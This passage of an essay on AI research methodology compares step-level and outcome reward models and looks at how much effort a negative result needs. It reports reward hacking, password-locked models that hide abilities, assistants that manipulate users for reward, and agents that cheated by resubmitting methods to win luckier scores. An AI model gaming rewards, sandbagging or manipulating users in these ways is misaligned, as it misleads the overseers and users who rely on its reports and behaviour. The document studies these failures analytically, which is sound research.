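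No simple program can tell whether a sentence of reasoning is sound, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how a person would judge it. They can then use the reward model to pick the best of many solutions, which leaves the solver unchanged, or to train the solver, which risks reward hacking.

### Why step-level judgment looked safer

Much of the early interest in judging reasoning steps came from people who worried about what models would learn from outcome rewards. Ought (2022), a research organisation, compared two ways of building an AI adviser on business decisions. Developers could train it on returns, so that it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools for examining them. Ought preferred the second approach because long-range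 forecasting, policy and theoretical research offer few outcomes to train on, and because a capable system might eventually learn to game any outcome measure.

Uesato and colleagues explained how such gaming could arise. An assistant might deal with the same user for months and be rewarded for the user's total reported satisfaction. If it nudges the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, its later rewards go up, so training favours the nudge. If a person instead rates each action separately, the reward for the nudge doesn't depend on how the user's tastes later change, so training no longer favours the nudge for that reason.

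This removes an incentive for the behaviour but does not prevent it, and it works only if the rater can judge each action. A computer can measure how much power a chip design uses, for example, but rating each design decision requires an expert. Uesato and colleagues suggested debate as one way to help raters. They also warned that the steps a model writes down may not be the reasoning that produces its answer. They acknowledged that the argument about gaming had no experimental support yet, and that school mathematics could not provide any.

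### Similar answers, fewer faulty steps

Their experiment at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Huang's team later used to test self-correction. Annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake, if any. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels.

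Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong on 1,319 test problems, and how often a solution with the right final answer contained a faulty step. For the second measure, annotators judged 200 solutions per model. In every condition the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then chose one.

| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
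|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions that reached the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own solutions that reached the right answer | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| By imitating human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| By imitating human-written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
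| By imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| By imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

They concluded that the two kinds of feedback lead to similar final-answer error, but that a low rate of faulty steps requires step-level feedback or a reward model that emulates it. The evidence for fewer faulty steps comes mostly from comparing models that imitated human solutions with models that learned only from right answers, so it is weaker evidence about step-level rewards. With the same solver, using the reward model trained on steps instead of the one trained on outcomes gave about nine more right answers on 1,319 test problems, and about two fewer solutions with faulty steps out of 200. Either difference could be due to chance, especially as the annotators often disagreed. The 11.4 per cent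 in the second row would be 4.8 if both annotators had to find a fault, and 18.0 if one were enough.

Part of the reason for the tie is that the outcome reward model had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction.

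The design also made a tie likely. Because there were so few step labels, the step-level reward model started from the outcome-level model's weights and was then adjusted very gently. This kept the two models similar, so the experiment could reveal little about what a large number of step labels would add.

### The same comparison with eighty times the labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual solution steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They built their solver and main reward models on GPT-4 and used competition problems from MATH, which are much harder than those in GSM8K. The step-level reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. The solver wrote up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked the one with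 the highest score.

The step-level reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the outcome-level model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The step-level model picked a right answer for about 29 more problems than the outcome-level one. Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy between the two approaches.

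Lightman and colleagues listed three differences from the earlier study: a more capable model, harder problems and far more step-level feedback. They attributed the different result mostly to the amount of feedback. In their experiments, a little step-level feedback led to accuracy similar to that from a lot of outcome feedback, as in 2022, but step-level feedback did better as they added more of it. They thought model size mattered less because smaller models also benefited.

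The main comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The team had directed its annotators towards wrong solutions that the current reward model found convincing, which made each step label more useful but gave the outcome model no similar benefit. They then ran smaller experiments that trained both kinds of model on the same data, using the large step-level reward model in place of the annotators, and step-level feedback still did better. Their explanation is therefore fairly well supported, although nobody repeated the GSM8K comparison with 800,000 labels to confirm it.

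The researchers deliberately left the solver unchanged. Their experiment showed that step-level judgments are good for choosing among solutions, but it did not test what would happen if a solver were trained against them.

Human labels on this scale are expensive, so others automated the work. A common method has a model finish a partial solution many times, then labels the latest step by how often the finished versions reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports 1.5 million step labels produced this way with Google's Gemini models and no human annotators. But these labels still depend only on final answers, so a faulty step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it. No person has endorsed the reasoning either, and human endorsement was the point of the safety argument.

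### DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers had already experimented with a version of their reinforcement-learning method that rewarded individual reasoning steps, because they thought a single reward at the end might not be enough for complex problems. For R1-Zero, they instead rewarded only the correct final answer and the required layout.

The method works on groups of solutions. For each question the model writes 16 solutions, and a program gives each one a reward r. Training then makes a solution more or less likely according to

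A = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

If four of the 16 answers are right and all have the required layout, each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. As the model improves, right answers to easy questions get lower scores, and most of the training signal comes from questions it sometimes gets wrong. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

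The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a list of unsuccessful attempts. One was tree search in the style of AlphaZero, and the other was step-level reward models, for which the team gave three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are difficult to collect in large numbers.
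- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up costs computation and complicates the process.

The team said that such models were good at picking the best of several solutions, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were small compared with the extra computation they required. It added that its failures do not mean the approaches "are incapable of developing effective reasoning models".

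The verdict is modest, and little published evidence supports it. The entry gives no scores, model sizes or number of step labels, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly the team tried. The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned reward model, and DeepSeek also avoided outcome-level reward models for reasoning tasks. Its real choice was therefore between a learned reward model and a program that checks the answer against the correct one.

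The outcome-only method looked like a failure at first. The team began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve, and the team recommended that others test the method only on sufficiently large models. But in another experiment in the same report, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 training updates, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The starting model's knowledge of mathematics may have mattered as much as its size.

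### Learned judges return

Ten months later, another team at DeepSeek trained a solver against a learned judge after all. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wrote that models trained on final answers still often produce invalid proofs, and often approve proofs with obvious flaws when asked to check them. Many theorems also have no final answer for a program to compare. Their training went as follows:

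1. Mathematicians graded proofs that a model had written: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, 0 for fundamentally flawed.
2. A verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then grade it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its grade and s the mathematician's.
3. This reward had a loophole, since the verifier could give the right grade and invent the flaws. The team trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed flaws existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result.
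4. A generator learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier's grade for the proof made up 76 per cent of the reward, and the accuracy and honesty of the assessment made up the other 24 per cent.
5. As the generator improved, the team ran the verifier many times on each new proof, kept the flaws that most meta-verifications confirmed, and retrained the verifier on the results. In the last two rounds this replaced human grading completely.

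The meta-verifier rated the verifier's analyses at 0.85 before the change in step 3 and 0.96 after it, while the accuracy of the verifier's grades stayed the same. That measurement is slightly circular, since the meta-verifier also supplied the reward. The competition results are better evidence, because mathematicians marked the proofs. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

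These scores also needed a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times before revising any, with up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues did not report results for the same model trained with a different reward, so it is unclear how much the learned judge contributed.

Their design answers the objections in the R1 report fairly directly. The verifier grades whole proofs, so nobody has to define a step. The meta-verifier and repeated checks make the grades more reliable, and the team repeatedly retrained the judge, which the R1 team had wanted to avoid. The design revives learned judges of reasoning, but it less clearly revives step-level rewards, because the generator receives one grade for a whole proof, even though the verifier must go through the key steps to produce it.

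### Step-level scores with an outcome check

Work on judging individual steps has also continued, mostly with reward models that write an assessment before giving a score. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning about a step before labelling it correct or incorrect. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers two methods that need no step labels. PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the solver's latest attempts. RL Tango trains a solver and a step-checking verifier together and rewards both based on outcomes.

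*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why rewarding outcomes alone might be enough. In its method, TIPS, a verifier reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the outcome is correct. Only the final prediction earns a reward, but a verifier that assesses the steps correctly is more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so training also improves its checking of steps. Uesato and colleagues had noticed this effect in their outcome reward model, and TIPS uses it deliberately. Their caution that the effect depends on tasks in which faulty steps lead to wrong outcomes still applies.

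Other recent results support part of DeepSeek's complaint. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step-level scores, taken at face value, can reward fluent but wrong solutions. Its method, PROGRS, removes the scorer's systematic bias on wrong solutions and gives less weight to unstable scores. With these corrections the solver improved on several mathematics tests, and further experiments indicated that the gain came from the corrections and not simply from adding step-level rewards. The survey describes a similar precaution in a code-writing method that rewards good reasoning only if the final program works. In *VeriGate* (2026), researchers assume that step-level feedback is useful and look for a way to add it without losing the reliability of the outcome check.

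Step-level judges may also transfer poorly to harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that they typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that any learned judge of steps can be gamed just as a learned judge of outcomes can, and proposes checks written as programs. Such checks are hard to write for ordinary prose, so they suit only some tasks.

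### Where the experiments disagree

| | Model | Step labels | Task | Use of the reward | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | 9,856, by people | School mathematics | Selection and training | Final answers; faulty steps |
| Lightman and colleagues | Based on GPT-4 | About 800,000, by people | Competition problems with answers | Selection only | Final answers |
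| DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 671 billion parameters | Not published | Mathematics, code and science | Training | Final answers and cost |
| Shao and colleagues | A later DeepSeek model | None; grades for whole proofs, later automatic | Proofs | Training and selection | Experts' marks |

Uesato's and Lightman's results differ on final-answer accuracy. The number of labels explains the difference reasonably well, because Lightman also found a tie when step labels were scarce.

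Lightman's success and DeepSeek's failure are compatible because they used step-level reward models for different purposes. Lightman used one to choose among finished solutions, and DeepSeek agreed that such models do this well. DeepSeek found them unhelpful in training, a use Lightman had not tried.

The conflict between Uesato and DeepSeek is harder to dismiss, since both used learned rewards in training. When Uesato and colleagues started from models that had imitated human solutions, training against a reward model left 12.7 to 12.9 per cent of answers wrong, compared with 14.2 per cent when they rewarded correct answers directly. DeepSeek found that learned rewards were not worth the resources they required and encouraged reward hacking. The most likely explanation is the difference in how much each team trained. Uesato's solver imitated the best of 96 attempts for at most five rounds,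 so it had little opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates. DeepSeek saw a similar problem with a reward model for helpfulness, which it used for only the last 400 updates of R1's final stage because longer training could lead to hacking. But no experiment above varied the length of training against a step-level reward model, so this explanation remains a guess.

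R1's success also does not refute Uesato's finding about faulty steps. DeepSeek measured whether answers were right, and Uesato and colleagues had already found outcome feedback adequate for getting right answers. Shao and colleagues later found in proofs the weakness that Uesato's faulty-step figures had suggested. *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a 2026 study that compares outcome-only, step-only and combined rewards in small models, still calls the effect of step-level rewards in this kind of training an open question.

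Researchers disagree partly about what the reasoning is for. DeepSeek left it unconstrained because its researchers suspected that human patterns would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the team added a reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance slightly. Ought and Uesato's team wanted people to approve the reasoning because a system that people can follow is easier to supervise, and they might have accepted a larger loss in performance. None of these experiments tested whether step-level rewards discourage a model from manipulating its users or its reward.

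## How much exploration a negative result needs

A failed experiment is strong evidence against a method if it would nearly always have detected a working one, but hardly any evidence if it would usually have missed one. DeepSeek's researchers published too little about their attempts with step-level reward models for outsiders to judge how likely those attempts were to detect a working method.

Of the four dimensions of exploration depth, the search over settings and the strength of the test are fairly easy to quantify. Design variants are harder to count. No such calculation works for system size, because a trend among small models can reverse in a larger one, as happened on several of the inverse-scaling tasks.

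### Missing a setting that works

Suppose a method works with a share p of its possible settings, and a researcher draws settings at random. Each draw fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the possible settings work, the chance that n random trials find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, use this formula for a target that fills 1 per cent of the possible settings. If 5 per cent of the settings work, 59 random trials give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

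| Share of settings that work | Trials for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that ten trials all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 25% | 11 | 6% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |

If one setting in twenty works, ten trials will probably all fail. Huang's team tested self-correction on GPT-4-Turbo with four review prompts. If a third of all prompts had worked and the team had drawn theirs at random, all four would still have failed about a fifth of the time. People write prompts with some skill, so the real chance of missing a working prompt was probably lower. Later work also found no prompt that clearly succeeded.

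The formula holds only if the trials are random and independent and a single trial is enough to recognise a success. The range must also contain a setting that works, and in several of the cases above it did not. The first steering tests of sparse autoencoders picked features by the text that activated them, and trying more steering strengths would not have tested other ways of picking features. The learning rules of 1960 could not have trained a hidden layer at any step size. In such cases p is zero within the range, so a longer search only makes a mistaken verdict look better supported.

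Many researchers search on a grid, choosing a few values for each setting and running every combination. Bergstra and Bengio compared this with random draws for small neural networks on eight image-classification tasks. Random searches of 8 trials did as well as or better than grids that averaged 100. On any one task, only one to four of the seven settings mattered much, and which ones mattered varied by task. A grid of nine trials over two settings tries only three values of each, so if just one setting matters, nine random draws test three times as many values of it.

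A large random search also gives an estimate of p that others can use. On one task, classifying pictures of rectangles, Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 trials and looked at how well small samples of them did. They concluded that if someone repeats the experiment and the first four random trials all score below 70 per cent, the settings are probably not the problem. A few failures are quite informative on that task because good settings are common. On two other tasks, the best result still varied a good deal between searches of 16 or 32 trials. Twenty failed settings are therefore little evidence against a method unless we know roughly how common good settings are for that kind of method.

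When Bergstra and Bengio widened the search to include choices about how to prepare the images, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat grid search consistently, because many of the new options hurt performance. With 64 trials or more, though, the wider search found better networks than the narrower one.

### The winner can depend on the budget

Negative results in machine learning are usually comparisons, so the effort spent on the baseline matters as well. Suppose a baseline scores 65 whatever its settings. A new method scores 80 with one setting in ten and 60 with all the others. After n random trials, the expected best score of the new method is

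80 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 60 × 0.9ⁿ

This gives 62 after one trial, 63.8 after two, 65.4 after three and 73.0 after ten. On average, researchers who stop after two trials will find that the method loses to the baseline, and those who run ten will find that it wins by eight points.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give the general version:

E(best of n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

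The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The bracket is the probability that the best of n draws is v. Researchers can compute the whole curve from trials they have already run.

Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of sorting sentences into five classes by sentiment: logistic regression, which is a simple weighted vote over word counts, and a convolutional network. They ran 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better beyond that. After all 50 trials, the network's best accuracy was only slightly higher, at 40.5 per cent against 39.8 per cent for logistic regression.

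In another comparison they measured the budget in computing time. They gave a classifier information about words in three ways: a fixed table of numbers representing each word, a pretrained language model left unchanged, or the same model with further training. The fixed table did best on budgets under two hours, the unchanged model on budgets from about six hours to a day, and the further-trained model on a budget of ten days. An earlier study had concluded that leaving the language model unchanged was better, but in these experiments that was true only for the middle budgets.

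Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, giving the winner more trials will not change the conclusion. If the method with the large budget wins, either the method or the budget could be the reason. So a new idea that loses to a baseline others have tuned for years may have lost only because of the difference in tuning. The loss is more convincing if the idea's supporters tuned it harder than the baseline.

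Giving each model the same number of trials does not make a comparison fair either, because past experience has already narrowed the ranges people search for popular models. Dodge and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how they searched. Of fifty papers they sampled at random from a 2018 conference, 74 per cent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10 per cent gave the number of trials and 8 per cent the ranges searched.

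Their formula is biased and tends to give estimates that are too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, which also derives an unbiased alternative. The formula treats the draws as if they could repeat. With 50 trials and the largest budget, 50, it therefore gives the best observed score a weight of only 64 per cent, although the search did find that score. The error probably matters most when good settings are rare, which is also when a method is most at risk of being judged a failure too early.

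### Enough judgments to see a difference

A researcher who has found a good setting can still miss its benefit by testing on too few questions. Suppose judges are right with probability p₁ under the baseline and p₂ under the new method. With the usual significance level of 5 per cent, the number of independent judgments per condition that gives 80 per cent power is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

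For a rise from 75 to 80 per cent, the bracket is 0.1875 + 0.16 = 0.3475. Dividing by 0.05² gives 139, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,090 questions per condition. A rise from 74 to 84 per cent needs only about 260, because doubling the difference cuts the number to roughly a quarter. With fifty questions per condition and a baseline of 62 per cent, the researcher in the first section could reliably detect only a rise to about 86 per cent or more.

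The 74 and 84 per cent come from Michael's experiment, which had 96 sessions of human consultancy and 154 of human debate. If the true difference is ten points, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference a little less than half the time. Significant results from such small experiments also tend to overstate the effect, because only samples that happen to show a large difference reach significance.

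The null result on one-turn debate is better supported than that. Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments, two for each question, and three workers judged each question in each condition. That makes about 4,400 judgments per condition, four times what a five-point gain requires. They were not independent, however, because 194 workers supplied them, or about 23 per worker in each condition. The standard correction divides the total by

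1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per worker and ρ measures how much alike two judgments by the same worker are. Workers did differ steadily. Their accuracy in one condition predicted their accuracy in the others, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.43. Those correlations are not ρ itself, but if ρ were 0.05, the 4,400 judgments would be worth about 2,100 independent ones.

Even with that correction, the margin of error on the difference would be under three points either way, and the arguments lowered accuracy slightly. The correction is probably too harsh, because the workers rotated through the three conditions and each condition used the same questions, which cancels out many of the differences between workers and between questions. The experiment had enough power to detect a five-point gain from one-turn arguments and found none.

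The two-turn study is harder to rate. Parrish and colleagues used 16 judges in the main task and compared each judge's performance across conditions, so the number of judges limits what the study could detect, however many questions each one answered. With 16 judges, such a test has 80 per cent power only if the average gain is at least about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the gain across judges. If that standard deviation were 8 points, the test would detect an average gain of 6 points about 80 per cent of the time, but it would miss a gain of 5 about a third of the time.

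In both studies, more judgments would have measured the same format more precisely without showing anything about other formats.

### How far a failure should lower confidence

Let b be someone's belief, before the experiment, that a method works, and let s be the probability that the experiment would detect it if it does. Assume there are no false positives, so that a method that doesn't work always fails the test. After a failure, the belief should be

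b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)]

With a prior belief of 30 per cent that a method works, and a test that gives no false positives and would detect a working method 90 per cent of the time, the probability that the method works despite a negative result is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 per cent. If the test would detect a working method only 30 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.21 / 0.91, or about 23 per cent.

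| Belief before the test | After failing a test with s = 30% | s = 60% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| 70% | 62% | 48% | 19% |

The assumption about false positives matters little here. If a useless method passed the test 5 per cent of the time, the two worked figures would rise only to 4.3 and 24 per cent. The assumption would matter much more in interpreting a success, because a useless method could have passed by luck.

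Two people can agree about an experiment and still disagree about the method if they began with different confidence in it. After the method fails a strong test, someone who was 70 per cent confident that it works is still 19 per cent confident, which may be enough to justify another attempt if the method would be valuable. Someone who began at 10 per cent has good reason to move on.

The value of s depends on every part of the test. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her model is large enough for the method to work at all. She tries 20 random settings, which gives a 64 per cent chance of finding a good one if 5 per cent of them are good, and she collects enough data for 80 per cent power. If these chances are independent, s is 0.6 × 0.64 × 0.8, or about 31 per cent. Each part looks reasonable, but together they make the weak test of the worked example. For s to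 reach 90 per cent with three equal chances, each would have to be about 97 per cent. With the conventional 80 per cent power, s can't exceed 80 per cent, however carefully the researcher does the rest.

Repeating a weak test helps mainly if the repetitions are independent. Two independent failures at s = 30 per cent lower a prior belief of 30 per cent to 17 per cent, and it takes six or seven such failures to match one failure at s = 90 per cent. Failures with a common cause add much less. All three perceptron groups lacked an efficient way to train hidden layers, so the third group's difficulties added little evidence to that from the first two.

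This calculation is weak because s is normally a guess. After a failure, an enthusiast can decide that the test was poor, and a sceptic can decide that it was good. Writing down s before the experiment helps, but it is better still to measure it by running the same procedure on a case where the effect is known to exist and seeing how often the procedure finds it.

### When evaluators conclude that a model can't do something

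People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have to defend their negative results. A developer may release a model because evaluators found that it could not, say, carry out a cyberattack by itself, and that finding is wrong if a better prompt would have been enough. Elicitation is the effort spent on prompts, tools and training to bring out what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute argues in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that evaluators should measure a model at the upper limit of its abilities, and that good elicitation helps them avoid underestimating it.

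METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published unusually specific guidelines for deciding when the effort has been enough. Evaluators split their tasks into a development set, on which they may improve the model as much as they like, and a test set for the final score. They begin by training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and by giving it the best software available for working on long tasks. Then they read its failures and sort them:

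- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, which a little further training would remove.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of its allowance of text before it finishes.

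Evaluators keep working on the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and either addressed all major types of failure or fixed the five most important causes and found new causes still appearing. On the test set, they again correct spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but they do not correct the remaining real failures. Another party can then check the records of the failed runs.

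At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. METR recommends testing the declaration later by having another team try. This standard is more demanding than a count of trials because the evaluators must explain each failure. It also catches problems that a count would miss, such as failure on relatively easy tasks, which METR treats as a possible sign of bad elicitation.

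The guidelines have had little testing. METR wrote that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as described, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Later in 2024, METR evaluated OpenAI's o1 models and could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities. A little work on the surrounding software had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Under a rule like METR's, the evaluation therefore did not produce a negative result.

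Evaluators can also measure how well their elicitation works. METR suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested several techniques on models with hidden abilities, without using the password. Further training recovered the abilities better than techniques such as few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's answer. *The Elicitation Game* also notes that people have found hidden abilities in models long after their release.

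If the same holds for ordinary models, a failure after further training is stronger evidence that an ability is missing than a failure after any number of prompts. Self-correction fits this pattern, because training worked after prompting had failed. But an ordinary model may lack the ability, whereas a password-locked model certainly has it. The experiment measures s for abilities that resemble the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely natural abilities resemble them.

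Better elicitation can greatly improve the score of either the baseline or the method being tested. Huang's clearer first prompt nearly doubled the baseline's score and removed the apparent benefit of self-correction. Arad's filter, together with other differences in the experiment, nearly tripled one steering score and removed part of the method's apparent failure.

METR's standard therefore needs some adjustment before researchers apply it to methods. Evaluators of dangerous abilities mainly fear underestimating a model, so they can count a fixable failure as a success. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that this may overestimate the model if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. A researcher comparing a method with a baseline can't count fixable failures as successes for only one of them. She can still read each failure and say why it happened, as METR requires. Barnes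 and Christiano did something close to this with human debate, when they fixed one dishonest strategy after another until they reached obfuscated arguments, for which they had no fix.

### Agents that keep trying

All these standards take time to meet, which partly explains why so few negative results meet them. AI agents can now do some of the work. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

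Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. Each agent repeated the following cycle:

1. It read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, and chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model checked the code, and rejected it if it used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
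4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that a method closed. It combined three to five tests so that a method with no gain on any one of them scored zero overall. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap, for flattery, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking. On all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen.

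For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the behaviours. The experimenters implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, and a researcher cost $150.

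Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted one version of an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from each result. The experiment is therefore better evidence about iteration than about who has better ideas. Experienced people with a working day and no feedback produced several ideas that would count as failures if judged only on that version. Nobody knows how many of those ideas would have worked after twenty revisions. Other researchers, particularly at the leading companies, might also have done better with more time and resources.

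The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of them would on average look about 5 points better than it was. The agents sometimes exploited this deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The study reported no methods from the cheating attempts. The results on the unseen test and on larger models suggest that the gains were mostly real.

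The agents made many attempts, but these mostly varied settings and small details and covered relatively few designs. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following one well-known paper. For power-seeking, 95 per cent belonged to a single family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues made two additional agents discard ideas that a model judged not new enough, the scores were as good or better. In open-ended audits, the newer method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

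### What cheap search would and wouldn't fix

At half an hour per trial, the 59 trials needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a one-in-twenty setting take about 30 hours on one graphics processor, or six hours on five. Researchers will soon have little excuse for trying only a few settings when a method can be tested on that scale. Agents could tune the baseline just as thoroughly, and they would need to, because otherwise the method they were working on would gain the advantage that established methods now have.

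Automated search could also improve the record of failures. Before each result came in, the system froze a written description of the agents' method, so later researchers could see exactly what had failed. Few of the papers Dodge and colleagues sampled reported even the number of trials.

However, searching more makes false positives more common. Someone who tries 300 versions of a useless method will find a few that look good, and could conclude too early that the method works. The remedy is a test not used in the search, such as the unseen benchmark in Chen's study.

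Model size would remain a problem. The agents worked mostly on models of two to seven billion parameters, and a method that needs a model a hundred times larger would fail in every half-hour run. Chen and colleagues did run agents for a week on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, so the approach can be used on larger models, but each trial takes more compute as the model grows. They also expect some failures of AI systems to appear only during work that lasts for days. Testing for those would require long runs and leave time for fewer attempts.

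Above all, the agents needed a score they could compute without people. Chen and colleagues chose their ten behaviours because public tests existed for them, and they contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. An agent can tune the prompts of two debaters overnight, using a model judge and questions with known answers. But testing whether debate helps people takes a person's time for every data point. Michael's team collected 413 sessions in all, and detecting a five-point advantage for debate over consultancy would take about 2,200 for that comparison alone. Using model judges would save that time, but in Carro's experiments people and models could respond quite differently to the same debates.

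## Which stops were premature and which were justified

A researcher can be right to stop working on a method and wrong to say it doesn't work. The table therefore quotes the verdict on each method. The years run from the verdict, or from the last serious attempt, to the first result that contradicted the verdict.

| Case | Effort before stopping | Verdict as stated | What changed before the revival | Years between | What still holds |
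|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks, 1969 | Three main groups, for several years | Minsky and Papert's guess that the extension was "sterile" | Back-propagation, then graphics processors and large image collections | 17 to back-propagation, 43 to the ImageNet result | The theorems about one adjustable layer; parity is still hard to learn |
| Neural translation, 1997 | A few papers from two Spanish groups | None in print | Thousands of times more weights and text; gated units | 17 | The 1997 design was too slow for a full vocabulary on 1997 computers |
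| Games learned by self-play, 1996 | Early attempts at chess, Go and checkers | A common belief that the method worked only in backgammon | Convolutional layers, experience replay, far more computation | 17 | Learning once from each move, in order, is probably not enough |
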